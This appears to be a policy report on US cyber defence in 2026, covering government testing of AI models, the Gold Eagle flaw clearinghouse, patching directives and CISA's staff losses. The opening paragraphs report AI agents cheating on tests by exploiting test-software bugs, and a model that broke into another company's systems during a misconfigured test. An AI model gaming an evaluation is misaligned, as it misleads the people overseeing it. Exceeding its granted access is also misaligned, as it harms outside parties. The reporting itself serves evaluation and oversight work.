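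Models can also cheat on tests. CAISI has published a research post on cheating in tests of AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves. An agent might complete a hacking exercise by exploiting a mistake in the test software instead of the flaw it was supposed to find, and a tester who checked only the result would overrate the agent's hacking ability. Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on agent evaluations, told the Associated Press that testers need to look at every step an agent took. When a run lasts many hours, a small staff has a lot to read.

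Tests on an undefended practice network also may not show how a model would perform against a real network with a security team. Testers can add human defenders, but they are expensive and vary in skill, so the same model might succeed against one team and fail against another. The NSA is unusually well placed to run such tests because it employs both attackers and defenders. Even so, it would need to repeat them many times to get a reliable figure, and it has only 30 days.

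Government testers will have to choose between a sealed network, which is safe but artificial, and an open one, which is more realistic but can let the model reach real systems. Meta disclosed in August that its Muse Spark 1.1 model had broken into another company's systems during a cybersecurity test. The testing firm Irregular had misconfigured the test environment and accidentally given the model internet access. The model found a flaw in the company's service and made unauthorized changes.

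Finally, governments depend heavily on the developers. The companies choose which version to submit, and they know best how to get good performance out of it. An outside team with a few weeks may fail to find an ability that the developer's own engineers, or a patient attacker, would find later. The first detailed information about Mythos Preview came from Anthropic. Independent testing firms help, but they too need the developers' permission, and the Associated Press notes that the companies can limit their access or stop using them. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a technology nonprofit, asks what government testing is for if the largest developers are also encouraged to test themselves and hire outside evaluators. Unlike developers and outside evaluators, the government can compare a model's methods with secret intelligence about real attacks, and it can test every developer's models on the same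 tasks without having a product to sell.

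## How the government handles software flaws found by AI

Gold Eagle, the clearinghouse that Executive Order 14409 called for, receives, checks and ranks software flaws that people find with AI. The White House (2026) launched it in July and promised to patch flaws at a speed and scale never seen before. Gold Eagle relies on several older federal systems, and most repairs still depend on the people who write and run the software.

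### How many flaws there are

Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 new vulnerabilities had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, more than twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck attributes most of the increase to AI. It counts 1,363 flaws that attackers have used, or about 1.4% of the total. For 2025, BriefGlance's *VulnCheck Report* (2026) put the figure at 422 out of more than 40,000. The number of exploited flaws seems to have roughly tripled, although VulnCheck published the 2025 figure in February and may have learned of more attacks since.

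A higher count of reported flaws is partly good news, because most of them were probably in the software already and defenders can't fix a flaw until somebody finds it. But repairs are not keeping up with the discoveries.

Large companies are best able to handle the flaws that AI finds. Microsoft fixed more than 1,400 flaws in October, more than in any full year before 2026, according to Krebs on Security's *Microsoft Patches More Than 1,400 Security Flaws*. Microsoft credits language models for the volume. Most open-source projects have far fewer staff, and volunteers maintain many of them.

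Anthropic keeps a public ledger of flaws that its models find in other people's software. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and co-wrote the international standards for disclosing and handling vulnerabilities, checked it in July. She wrote in her consultancy's *Gold Eagle* that maintainers had patched only 97 of nearly 1,600 valid reported flaws. By November, VulnCheck counted 217 flaws marked as fixed and another 4,866 reported to maintainers, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*. If the two counts are comparable, Anthropic reported nearly 30 new flaws between July and November for every one that maintainers fixed. The real ratio may be lower. Moussouris complained that Anthropic was not keeping the ledger current, and maintainers may fix a flaw without telling the company.

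### From a report to an installed patch

A flaw can pass through five national systems between its discovery and its repair.

| System | What it does | Who is responsible |
|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle | Takes in reports of flaws found with AI, removes duplicates and checks the rest | Treasury, with CISA and the Defense Department |
| VINCE (Vulnerability Information and Coordination Environment) | Gives the finder, the software's maker and the coordinators a private place to work on a flaw | The CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, with CISA as sponsor |
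| CVE (Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures) list | Gives each flaw a standard number | CISA, as sponsor |
| National Vulnerability Database | Adds severity scores and other details to CVE entries | NIST |
| Known Exploited Vulnerabilities (KEV) catalog | Lists flaws that attackers have used | CISA |

If a researcher uses an AI model to find a flaw in an open-source program that water companies run, they can report it directly to the program's maintainers. Dan Lorenc, who heads the software security firm Chainguard, expects most people to start there and to use a national system only when a flaw needs national coordination, according to Cybersecurity Dive's *AI-powered vulnerability clearinghouse faces deep skepticism, major challenges* (2026). The researcher can also submit the flaw through VINCE, which accepts anonymous reports, according to CISA's *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure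 Program*.

Accounts of how Gold Eagle relates to VINCE have changed. At the launch, Cybersecurity Dive described VINCE as the core of Gold Eagle, where anyone could report a flaw. On August 14, CISA gave a different account, in which Gold Eagle now screens incoming reports and those that meet the standards for coordinated disclosure become cases in VINCE (ExecutiveGov, 2026). The National Law Review (2026) also describes the two as separate platforms. CISA's account is probably more reliable because it is later and CISA helps run the program.

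The next job is to remove duplicates, since several people may point the same model at the same code and report the same flaw. CISA's analysts compare each new report with existing CVE entries, old cases and earlier publications, according to the presentation *Vulnerability Disclosure handling* (Open Charge Alliance, 2026). Gold Eagle is meant to do this sorting at a much larger scale.

Then someone has to establish that the flaw is real. CISA's analysts normally ask the vendor, and a government-supported laboratory can assess the technical impact if necessary. Asking the vendor takes up its time even when the report is bad, so a clearinghouse that rejected bad reports first would help. Lorenc thinks the worry about bad reports is "probably a bit outdated" because users of Mythos and similar models have become much better at separating real flaws from nonsense. Moussouris thinks validation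 is still largely human work, noting that even Anthropic relies on people for it. Both could be right if models now produce fewer bad reports but a person still has to confirm the good ones.

Large companies also struggle with this step. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) for November 15 cites a survey by the security company ProjectDiscovery covering organizations with at least 5,000 employees. Nearly half of their security teams closed or postponed findings they had not fully verified, and blamed a lack of time.

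CERT/CC and CISA rank confirmed flaws using Stakeholder-Specific Vulnerability Categorization, which sorts them by urgency without giving them a numerical score. Moussouris doubts that any central body can produce one ranking for everybody, since a hospital, a bank and a federal agency may need to fix the same flaws in a different order. She is right about factors that vary by organization, such as whether a vulnerable machine can be reached from the internet. But whether criminals are already using a flaw is the same for everyone, and the government may find out first.

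If the maintainers do not know about the flaw yet, the coordinator tells them privately through VINCE, and everyone involved keeps quiet while they write a patch. CISA wants the vendor, the finder and the agency to publish at the same time, according to its *Coordinated Vulnerability Disclosure Process*. This secrecy depends on trust, because the labels that mark who may see a report have no legal force, according to Hackaday's *This Week In Security* (2026). The Hackaday article describes at least two broken embargoes in one week of October. In one, details of a flaw called php2shell appeared on a public forum a day early. The security company Akamai said that a researcher then published a reconstruction before a patch existed, and that attempts to exploit the flaw began before most administrators had heard of it.

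Once the flaw is public, anyone can look up its CVE number, but the entry may not be much use by itself. Of 1,552 open-source vulnerabilities disclosed in 2025, 64% lacked severity scores, according to research by the software company Sonatype in ITPro's *Security experts claim the CVE Program isn’t up to scratch anymore*. NIST's database is supposed to fill such gaps, but NIST now adds context to only some flaws. Michael Daniel, a former White House cyber coordinator, blames a shortage of staff and money in Roll Call's *Cyber information-sharing law stuck in Senate stalemate* (2026). Small water companies, unlike banks, often can't buy the missing analysis from a private firm.

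AI can speed up patching. Help Net Security's *Week in review* (2026) for November 22 reports that Canonical, which develops the Ubuntu operating system, lets paying customers install patches written by AI agents before its engineers finish reviewing them. Those customers get protection earlier but have to do more of the testing themselves.

The researcher's flaw remains dangerous until the water companies install the patch, and publishing a patch can help attackers by showing them what was wrong with the old code. Google's security researchers found at least one attack operation that turned a newly released patch into a working attack without human help. In March the security firm Mandiant, which Google owns, said exploits appeared an average of seven days before patches. Installation can be slow. In a survey by the European Union's cybersecurity agency, 45% of IT service providers took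 more than three months to apply critical patches to critical systems.

If attackers use the flaw, CISA may add it to the KEV catalog. Even old flaws can qualify, and CISA listed one in Microsoft Office with a CVE number from 2009 alongside one from 2026. On April 30 the catalog held 1,585 entries, 30 of them added in the previous 30 days, according to the personal dashboard *threatbook* (7h3ram, 2026). VulnCheck's figure of 1,363 exploited flaws for 2026 is about 130 a month. The two lists use different rules, and one month is a small sample, but CISA's catalog is probably missing many flaws that VulnCheck counts.

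### An invented example of ranking

Attackers use so few flaws that even a fairly accurate filter produces mostly false alarms. This example uses round numbers close to the real counts for 2026, but the filter and its error rates are invented.

Out of 100,000 flaws, attackers use 1,363. The filter catches 90% of those, or about 1,227. It also wrongly marks 5% of the other 98,637 as urgent, which adds about 4,932. Of the roughly 6,160 flaws marked urgent, attackers use only about one in five.

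| | 5% false alarm rate | 2.5% false alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| Exploited flaws caught | 1,227 | 1,227 |
| False alarms | 4,932 | 2,466 |
| Total marked urgent | about 6,160 | about 3,690 |
| Share that matters | 20% | 33% |
| Exploited flaws missed | 136 | 136 |

Halving the false alarm rate shortens the list by 40% and makes one item in three worth checking. If each item takes an analyst half a day to check, the longer list requires about 12 analysts a year and the shorter one between 7 and 8. Catching more of the exploited flaws helps much less. A filter that caught all of them but kept the 5% false alarm rate would still produce a list in which only 22% of the items mattered.

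The 136 missed flaws may still do the most harm, since a hospital can lose its records because of a missed flaw, while a false alarm only wastes some staff time. A clearinghouse that judged its filter only by how short the list was could end up ignoring more real threats. It also has to filter each flaw before anyone knows how attackers will behave.

### Directive 26-04 and the three-day deadline

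CISA faced the same problem of too many flaws on the government's own networks. On June 10 it issued Binding Operational Directive 26-04, an order that federal civilian agencies must follow. CISA (2026) wants them to fix the most dangerous flaws quickly and put off the less dangerous ones. Agencies have to consider four things:

- whether the vulnerable machine is exposed to the public internet
- whether the flaw is in the KEV catalog
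- whether attackers can automate the attack
- how much control a successful attack gives them

The shortest deadline for federal civilian agencies to patch a flaw is three days. ExecutiveGov's *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* says this deadline applies when the flaw is on an exposed machine and attackers have already used it, can exploit it automatically and can use it to take full control of the machine.

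Requiring all four conditions should keep the emergency list short, and the condition that attackers have already used the flaw avoids most of the false alarms in the invented example. But the shortest deadline does not apply until someone has been attacked and CISA has found out. VulnCheck's report on 2025 found that attackers had used about 29% of known exploited flaws on or before the day the flaws became public. No patching deadline could have stopped those first attacks. The directive partly allows for this by requiring agencies, in certain cases, to check whether an intruder got in before they applied the patch.

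It is too early to say whether agencies can meet the deadlines. They had 60 days to update their policies and have 180 days, until December 7, 2026, to comply with the full timetable. Tod Beardsley of the security firm runZero questioned whether three days was feasible, according to Ground News' *CISA Directive Revamps How Agencies Prioritize Vulnerable Systems*. An agency has to find every affected machine, test the patch and install it without breaking anything, and the November outages were linked to patching. But even three days may be too slow for some attacks, and Haigh, of Britain's NCSC, advises organizations to fix flaws within hours.

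Enforcement may also be weak. SecurityWeek notes that agencies which missed the deadlines under what appears to be the previous directive faced no penalty.

The directive reaches somewhat beyond the agencies. Agencies have to review their contracts with companies that run or support their systems, although the directive does not bind contractors, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). FedRAMP (2026), which approves cloud services for federal use, is making matching rules compulsory by December 7. CISA also encouraged states, local governments and critical infrastructure operators to adopt the same approach.

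### What critics say about Gold Eagle

The law firm Foley Hoag, in an analysis carried by Mondaq (2026), thinks Directive 26-04 matters much more than Gold Eagle because agencies must obey the directive, while Gold Eagle's advice is voluntary. It thinks the clearinghouse offers little to companies that already handle flaws well. Other critics think the clearinghouse could do some good, but in a narrower role than the White House describes.

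The most common complaint is that the world needs more fixes rather than more reports, and Anthropic's ledger supports this. Moussouris also thinks CERT/CC has too few analysts, and Cybersecurity Dive warned that without more funding, reports could wait weeks or months. The White House said Gold Eagle would use "the existing authorities and resources of the federal government", which does not suggest much new money. Carnegie Mellon responds that automation and AI will analyze and rank reports before they reach the analysts. That would make checking reports easier but would not give volunteer maintainers more time to write patches.

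The administration says it will help with repairs. The Record's *Trump administration unveils AI-supported clearinghouse for cyber vulnerabilities* reports that, at the clearinghouse's launch, a senior White House official described a team of government and industry engineers who would rank flaws and fix them. CyberScoop's *White House details ‘Gold Eagle’ clearinghouse for AI cyber threats* (2026) quotes another official promising to do "everything we can" for open-source maintainers. Neither account gives the team's size or a budget. CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* supports a government clearinghouse but also recommends that Congress pay for work in the weakest places, including open-source projects, small businesses and local utilities.

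Gold Eagle also overlaps with programs outside the federal government, as well as federal ones. The Linux Foundation has started Akrites, Chainguard has started Athena, and IBM and Red Hat have started Lightwell, all to coordinate work on flaws or repair them. Alex Stamos, the chief security officer of the AI coding security firm Corridor, sees no need for the government to step in. He would rather see CISA hire more people and rebuild its relationships with industry. The Internet Governance Project's *Defending Cyberspace* (2026) also favors decentralized disclosure, citing Anthropic's Project Glasswing as its example. But Glasswing has run into the same shortage of repairs, so decentralization does not solve that problem either.

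CISA replies that Gold Eagle supplements private efforts rather than replacing them, according to GovCIO Media & Research's *Gold Eagle Aims to Bring ‘Machine Speed’ to Cyber Defense*. Lorenc, whose company runs Athena, hopes the programs can work together. He also thinks the government has a very important role in telling people about a flaw and what to do about it. His support is good evidence for that part of the plan, since he might be expected to play down a government rival. The government knows things about foreign hackers and criminal gangs that a private program may not.

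The administration's claim that it can avoid duplicate scanning is less convincing. Moussouris notes that Gold Eagle can coordinate only its participants, and other researchers will scan whatever they choose. She expects more benefit from preventing federal agencies from duplicating each other's scans.

Gold Eagle has no power to make a vendor write a patch or a company install one. The administration chose this deliberately, in keeping with Cairncross's promise not to turn the order into regulation. A voluntary system may also get more reports, because companies are less likely to confide in an office that can punish them. Moussouris does not think voluntary investment is enough, and suggests laws that make commercial vendors liable for insecure software. Some companies may feel pressure even without a new law. Mondaq's *White House Launches “GOLD EAGLE” AI Cybersecurity Clearinghouse* (2026)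 warns banks that their regulators may eventually expect them to take part, or at least to consider what the clearinghouse tells them.

It was also unclear at first who was in charge. CyberScoop reported that Treasury would manage Gold Eagle, but Foley Hoag complained that the administration had not disclosed which agency ran it day-to-day. CISA later said it was helping to run the clearinghouse. Wiley's September alert, *AI Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (also carried by Mondaq as *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing*), says Treasury, CISA and the Defense Department manage it together. Joint management may work if each agency has a clear job, but Moussouris argues that researchers and vendors have spent decades learning to trust CERT/CC and have no such relationship with Treasury.

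Carnegie Mellon's involvement may make firms more willing to share secrets. Its Software Engineering Institute, which houses CERT/CC, is a federally funded research center. The National Law Review explains that such centers must stay free of conflicts of interest and generally may not compete with private companies. However, it also notes that the Defense Department officially sponsors the institute, and that other departments can give it work only under limited conditions.

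A central store of unpatched flaws could be hacked even if its custodian is trusted. Moussouris calls such a store a "bug jackpot" for criminals and foreign governments, who could break into one database instead of a thousand companies. At the launch, officials had already begun taking in reports but said they were still building a way to distribute information about flaws without leaks.

The government does not appear to have published any results since the launch. The White House said in July that Gold Eagle had begun to receive and rank flaws, but gave no numbers. That month, Moussouris had asked for a baseline covering the share of flaws repaired, the time to patch and how often the same kind of flaw came back. Without one, it will be hard to separate Gold Eagle's effect from that of better models and the private programs. The administration has not named the participating companies,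 although Anthropic said it would take part.

### The law that protects companies that share

Companies may hesitate to tell the government, or each other, about an unpatched flaw because they could be sued or investigated. The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 reduces that risk by protecting companies from liability, including under antitrust law, when they share signs of a cyber threat. The law is usually called CISA 2015, which is easy to confuse with the agency CISA. A senior White House official said at the launch of Gold Eagle that it would be "fundamentally challenged" if Congress did not renew the law.

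The original law ran for ten years and expired on September 30, 2025. Congress has since passed short extensions, and has let the law lapse twice (Bureaucracy Times, *Congress Has Let the Government's Cyber Info-Sharing Law Lapse Twice*, 2026). The current extension ends on December 11, 2026.

A longer renewal has support in both parties. The main obstacle is Senator Rand Paul, the Republican chair of the Senate Homeland Security Committee, who wants to add a provision barring the government from pressuring social media companies to restrict speech. Senator Peters, who has sponsored two bills to extend the law for ten years, accuses Paul of confusing the information-sharing law with the agency, whose past work on online content angered Paul.

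The annual defense bill could bypass him. The House version would extend the information-sharing law through 2035, add definitions related to AI and require the government to be able to share threat information in real time. MeriTalk's *Industry Coalition Presses Congress for 10-Year Cyber Sharing Law Extension* (2026) reports that 35 business associations asked congressional leaders to keep that provision. *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (Richman, 2026) reports that on December 3 the Senate majority leader, John Thune, started the process for a large bill that would fund the government and might also include the defense bill. Government funding and the information-sharing law expire on the same day. The parties were still negotiating, partly over whether to cut off money for the war with Iran.

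If the bill fails, Congress could pass another short extension and leave the rest to the new Senate, which Democrats will control. Paul will therefore lose his chairmanship. Peters is retiring, but Senator Maggie Hassan, the committee's next most senior Democrat, co-sponsored one of his bills.

How much damage another lapse would do is uncertain. Daniel, who now leads an alliance of companies that share threat information, told Roll Call he had not seen "too much change" without a long-term law. He thought the uncertainty might have discouraged organizations from starting to share or from sharing more. Such reluctance matters more to Gold Eagle than to his alliance, because a new clearinghouse depends on companies forming new habits. Renewing the law might not be enough to persuade them. Shane Barney, a former security chief at a federal immigration agency, told GovCIO Media & Research that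 the government had given little detail about how it would protect companies that report flaws, and he wants stronger protections for them.

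## How CISA lost staff and is replacing them

Gold Eagle and Directive 26-04 gave CISA more work in 2026 while it had no confirmed director and about a third fewer employees than in January 2025. The administration has since decided that CISA is too small and is hiring again, but its proposed 2027 budget would cut hundreds of positions.

### Counting CISA's staff

CISA had about 3,300 employees in January 2025, according to MeriTalk (2026). Markwayne Mullin, who became homeland security secretary in March 2026, told a House committee on June 3 that the starting figure was 3,400 and the current one was about 2,200 (CyberScoop, *DHS Secretary Markwayne Mullin pinpoints optimal CISA staffing levels*, 2026).

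More exact counts exist for two dates in between. CISA had 2,540 employees at the end of May 2025, according to a shutdown plan from its parent department, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), reported by Cybersecurity Dive. In February 2026, the acting director told Congress the figure was 2,341 (Gottumukkala, 2026, *Potential DHS Shutdown Impacts*).

| Date | Employees | Loss since January 2025 |
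|---|---|---|
| January 2025 | 3,300 to 3,400 | |
| May 2025 | 2,540 | 760 to 860 |
| February 2026 | 2,341 | about 960 to 1,060 |
| June 2026 | about 2,200 | about 1,100 to 1,200 |

About 70% of the staff loss came in the first five months. Some reports said CISA had lost nearly 1,000 people by mid-2025, which is more than the DHS count implies. The difference may be due to people who had accepted buyouts and stopped work but were still on the payroll.

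The higher figure in budget documents, 3,732, is the number of funded positions, according to Federal News Network's *DHS budget request would cut CISA staff by 1000 positions* (2025). It is sometimes mistaken for a headcount, but more than 300 of those positions must have been empty even before the cuts.

According to figures cited at a Senate hearing on November 19, 2026, CISA still had nearly 1,000 fewer staff than in January 2025. If those figures are current, the agency has regained perhaps 100 to 200 people since June. But there had already been 998 departures by January 2026, according to an internal report, so the figures cited in November may be old.

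### What the 38% and 40% figures measure

DHS ran out of funding in mid-February 2026, and people soon described CISA as being at 38% of capacity. Senator Chuck Grassley repeated that figure in a letter to the department. The figure comes from Gottumukkala's testimony that 888 of the 2,341 employees would be "excepted", meaning the law let them keep working without pay because their jobs protected life or property. His successor, Nick Andersen, later put the share at about 40%.

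This share is a poor measure of the damage from the cuts, because most of CISA's staff are furloughed in any shutdown. According to CyberScoop, DHS planned to keep 960 of 3,117 employees (31%) at work in 2023, under President Biden. In 2025, it planned to keep 889 of 2,540 (35%). The number of employees excepted from furlough hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, but their share rose because the rest of the agency had shrunk.

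The lapse still did harm, although CISA kept its operations center open around the clock and continued to warn about urgent threats. Andersen's written testimony in *Funding Lapse and Security Gaps* (2026) describes delays to security assessments, training and incident response. CISA also stopped work on a rule that will require infrastructure companies to report cyberattacks, and canceled all seven public meetings about it.

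In April DHS called back about 1,200 CISA employees, according to Federal News Network's *DHS calling furloughed staff back to work despite shutdown* (2026). CISA could pay their salaries but fund little else. Andersen told House members that much of the agency's usual outreach was still not allowed, according to Nextgov's *CISA resources ‘more limited than I would like’ amid shutdown* (2026). Congress did not fund the department until April 30, more than three weeks after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview.

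The other 40% figure is older and measures something different, the share of jobs that were unfilled. In a memo of November 5, 2025, which Cybersecurity Dive obtained, Gottumukkala told staff that CISA had a vacancy rate of about 40% "across key mission areas". This describes a lasting shortage in those areas and does not cover the whole agency. Andersen told Congress in March 2026 that CISA had 1,000 vacancies in all. With a staff of about 2,300, that implies an overall vacancy rate of about 30%.

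### Which work lost people

CISA's first layoffs, in February 2025, removed more than 130 people, according to Bloomberg Government's *Homeland Security Axes Hundreds in Trump Federal Workforce Cuts* (2025). Those laid off included new employees on probation and members of CISA's red team, who break into networks with the owner's permission to find weak points. About 774 people then took buyouts or early retirement, according to Axios' *Another round of layoffs hits cyber defense agency* (2025). DHS also moved about 70 CISA employees to its other offices, including a handful to immigration enforcement, and sent CISA about 30 people in return.

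CISA's work with outside organizations suffered badly. Layoffs in October 2025 hit the divisions for infrastructure security and for relations with industry and other partners. One of the affected teams had contacted likely victims of hacking and explained the protections available to them, according to *The US has been cutting cyber defenses as AI boosts attacks*, a Washington Post story carried by the Daily Herald. The regional advisers and state coordinators who deal with local utilities were also among the hardest hit. A small water company would normally ask one of them what a model like Mythos Preview means for its equipment.

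CISA also lost threat hunters, who search networks for intruders that automatic defenses have missed. Their capacity had already fallen in 2025, and then six members of a threat-hunting and incident-response team resigned on a single day during the 2026 shutdown, as The Record's *CISA's acting chief warns shutdown is increasing cyber risks, causing resignations* reports. That is a large loss for a highly technical team, though a small one for the agency as a whole. Andersen cited the resignations as an example of the shutdown's effects, so they can't be blamed only on the earlier cuts.

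CISA's chief AI officer left in 2025, and the agency had not replaced her by May 2026. The clearest evidence on CISA's risk analysis, which works out how a failure in one industry would spread to others, is a proposed budget cut rather than a count of staff departures.

Nobody has published a thorough study of how the staff losses affected CISA's work. In August 2026, a group of House Democrats asked the Government Accountability Office to conduct one, writing that "little is known" about the effect on the agency's programs (Rep. Walkinshaw's office, 2026).

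### CISA's part in the Mythos response

Axios reported that CISA did not get early access to Mythos Preview, although other agencies did. CISA's staff therefore could not test the model on the software that utilities use, or check Anthropic's account of it for themselves. They had to rely on other people's tests when advising infrastructure companies.

Former officials and people in industry told Axios that CISA had played a small part in the response. One said that Andersen had not had much influence on it, and another described the agency as "at the table, not in the game". Michael Daniel, the former White House cyber coordinator, said that CISA would normally explain to policymakers how threats were changing and how companies were reacting, but now lacked "the bench strength" to do this. Companies no longer knew whom to send information to because so many of their contacts at the agency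 had left, and the remaining employees seemed less free to work with them.

The staff cuts cannot be the whole explanation. Even with 2,200 people, CISA was about sixty times the size of Cairncross's reported team, and testing one model doesn't take hundreds of employees. The shutdown kept most of the agency at home just before the announcement. The lack of an AI officer probably mattered too, since nobody was clearly responsible for asking for access.

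President Trump's distrust of CISA is another likely cause. A source familiar with his thinking told Axios that the agency's name reminds him of Chris Krebs, its first director, whom he fired after the agency vouched for the security of the 2020 election. If the source is right, hiring alone will not restore CISA's influence.

Mullin gave a different reason for CISA's secondary role in the executive order. When asked why Treasury was leading the clearinghouse for software flaws, he said that the biggest AI threats were about financial gain and that Treasury was working with CISA, according to The Record's *DHS chief signals efforts to reshape CISA*. Most cybercrime is for financial gain, but his answer fits badly with the administration's own worries about foreign governments attacking power and water systems.

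Some companies have also become reluctant to trust CISA. Three election technology companies told the news outlet Votebeat that they had been sharing less sensitive information with CISA, according to ASIS International's *CISA's Effectiveness Erodes* (2026). Some feared that the government might expose data about their vulnerabilities or use it against them. Banks and utilities may not share these fears, because elections are unusually political. Still, Gold Eagle asks companies for the same kind of information.

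### The administration's case for a smaller agency

CISA grew quickly under President Biden, adding more than 2,200 people between July 2021 and January 2025. The Trump administration argues that the agency took on too much as it grew, and a senior official told the Washington Post that excessive ambitions and "mission drift" justified the cuts. In the *Department of Homeland Security* chapter of the president's 2027 budget, the White House proposes returning CISA to defending federal networks and protecting critical infrastructure. It says some CISA offices, such as certain school safety programs, duplicate state and federal ones, and that the agency put censorship ahead of security.

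The argument about duplication and outside work has some merit. Cybersecurity Dive's list of positions that the budget would remove includes 223 for inspecting chemical plants under a law that has expired, 63 for preventing bombings and improving school safety, and 14 for election security. Another 301 were vacant, and CISA said none of those was critical to its mission. Few of these roughly 600 positions would have helped anyone deal with Mythos Preview.

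The censorship argument is a much weaker justification for a cut of this size. Bennie Thompson, the senior Democrat on the House Homeland Security Committee, said CISA was spending $2 million on countering information operations in 2023. That is less than a tenth of one percent of the agency's total budget of roughly $3 billion. CyberScoop's *Trump budget proposal would cut hundreds of millions more from CISA* (2026) also found that the 2027 proposal repeated the previous year's wording and promised to end programs that CISA had already closed.

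In January 2026 Gottumukkala told the House committee that CISA needed not a larger workforce but "a more capable and skilled one". The cuts were not a good way to get one, because they did not single out people who lacked skill. Mark Montgomery, who had helped design Cairncross's post, told the Washington Post that the reductions had fallen on young employees still on probation and on the most senior people, who qualified for buyouts.

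Gottumukkala also wanted the committee to judge CISA by its results. According to Cybersecurity Dive, he said the agency had helped more than 4,000 victims of cyberattacks and triaged more than 30,000 incidents in 2025. Those counts depend partly on how many attacks there were, and he gave no earlier year for comparison. He put attrition at about 7.5%, below the government average of 9.25%. Since the agency had lost about 30% of its staff, his figure must leave out most of the buyouts and layoffs.

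His claim that "we have the staff that we need" is the hardest to accept, because less than three months earlier he had told employees in a memo that losing staff limited CISA's ability to support national security and that the agency had to hire.

Mullin has since moderated the argument, saying that 2,800 people would be enough if states did more of the work and received money that CISA had saved. In June, CyberScoop found no administration proposal to move that money, and state officials said the cuts had made their jobs harder.

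### Weaknesses that were there before the cuts

Some experts doubted that CISA was protecting critical infrastructure well even when it had 3,300 people. CISA is the lead federal agency for the communications industry, yet the Chinese hacking group Salt Typhoon broke into several large American phone companies, and some of the intrusions went unnoticed for years. Andersen also blames problems that predate the recent staff losses. In September he said the country had made "a lot of really bad decisions" over decades and was relying on badly outdated technology, according to Smalley (2026), in *CISA head says agency must change quickly*.

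More staff would probably not have been enough to stop Salt Typhoon. CISA can order civilian agencies to fix their systems, but it mostly has to persuade phone companies to fix theirs. This supports Mullin's view that the agency should use its powers better, and perhaps the view that Congress should give it stronger ones. It doesn't support having a smaller staff, because persuading companies takes people they know and trust.

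### The return to hiring

Gottumukkala's November 2025 memo was the first sign of a change. It set a goal of hiring by the end of September 2026 but didn't include a target number of hires. Target numbers were added later and kept rising.

| Date in 2026 | What officials said |
|---|---|
| March | CISA wants to hire about 300 people |
| June 9 | The plan is for 329 hires, with about 180 offers due that month |
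| June 25 | CISA needs about 600 more people, which will probably take a year |
| September 9 | About 250 recruits are waiting for security clearances |
| November 24 | About 400 candidates are in hiring or clearance, and at least 600 more hires are planned |
| November 25 | CISA has added more than 200 people and expects more than 400 others |

The two November statements come from Andersen, as Sabin reports, and from the White House, in MeriTalk's *White House Details Cyber Policy Reorganization, CISA Hiring Push* (2026). The White House's figures of 200 new people and 400 candidates add up to the 600 that Mullin wanted. Andersen's "at least 600 more" may be the same total, or it may be in addition to the 400 candidates. If it is in addition, CISA would be trying to replace nearly everyone it lost. People who have not started work cannot yet help defend networks, and the White House did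 not say how the 200 new people had changed the overall headcount.

Mullin told Congress in June that CISA was "about half-staffed from what we need to be". He counted 2,200 employees and wanted 2,800, which is closer to 80%, but he was clearly no longer claiming that the agency had enough people. Mark Amodei, the Nevada Republican who chairs the House subcommittee that funds DHS, told the White House budget director, Russell Vought, that he didn't think anybody believed CISA had an effective workforce. Vought said he was willing to work with Mullin to add staff but had not received a formal request, according to CyberScoop's *Trump budget boss Russell Vought open to re-staffing CISA* (2026). By late November the administration had waived the limits on CISA's hiring.

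Andersen's priorities are the divisions for operations, cybersecurity, infrastructure security and emergency communications, along with the regional field staff. For infrastructure work, he prefers generalists to experts in one industry. "I need people that can pivot from day to day," he told reporters (Geller, 2026, *CISA looks to recruit general infrastructure security experts rather than sector-focused advisers*). A small agency facing unpredictable attacks has good reason to want this flexibility, but a generalist may not know which valve controller a water plant can safely switch off while it installs a patch.

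Former employees and others who follow the agency told CyberScoop that the layoffs could also deter candidates. Andersen has said that repeated shutdowns make CISA look like a poor employer to technical people.

### How fast the agency can grow

The wait for clearances limits how fast CISA can grow. In September, 250 recruits were waiting. If a clearance takes six months, the recruits are spread evenly over those months, and CISA replaces each one who leaves the queue, then about 42 people can start each month (250 / 6). The agency would grow only if fewer than 42 employees left each month.

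For a workforce of 2,200, Gottumukkala's figure of 7.5% annual attrition would mean about 14 departures a month, and the government average of 9.25% would mean about 17. CISA lost about 83 people a month in 2025. The table also shows a queue of 400 candidates, the number Andersen gave in November.

| | 250 in the queue | 400 in the queue |
|---|---|---|
| People starting each month | 42 | 67 |
| Monthly change if 14 leave | +28 | +53 |
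| Monthly change if 17 leave | +25 | +50 |
| Monthly change if 83 leave | −41 | −16 |

If CISA gained 28 people a month, it would need about 21 months to add Mullin's 600. With 400 people in the queue, it would need a little over 11 months, which is close to his estimate of a year. This makes his target plausible, but the second column is probably too optimistic because Andersen's 400 include candidates who have not yet reached the clearance stage.

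Keeping staff matters about as much as recruiting them, because each resignation CISA prevents leaves one fewer job to fill, and the employee who stays already has a clearance and knows the work. If people left at the 2025 rate again, the agency would shrink even with 400 people in the queue.

### The proposed cut for 2027

The president's budget came out on April 3, 2026, four days before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. Reports of its proposed cut to CISA range from about $360 million to $707 million. Nextgov's *Trump proposes cutting CISA election security program in FY27 budget* (2026) explains that the higher figure counts the programs the budget would reduce or end, and the lower one is what remains after transfers and other adjustments. CISA's budget documents give a net cut of about $385 million.

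The starting point was also uncertain, because the administration wrote its budget request before Congress had settled DHS's funding for 2026 (Congressional Research Service, *DHS Budget Request Analysis*, 2026).

The net figure may understate the loss to cybersecurity. Under the same budget, CISA would absorb an office that counters nuclear, biological and other weapons of mass destruction. The office's funding would raise CISA's total without paying for any defense against hackers.

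The plan to hire 600 people conflicts less than it seems to with the proposal to eliminate 867 positions. The budget would leave CISA with 2,865 positions, according to AFCEA, an association for people who work in military and security technology. That is more than the agency's present staff and slightly more than Mullin's 2,800. But the budget also limits CISA to 2,528 full-time equivalents, each of which is one person's full-time work for a year. That might be enough for 2027, because people who join partway through the year count for less, but it would not cover 2,800 people working all year.

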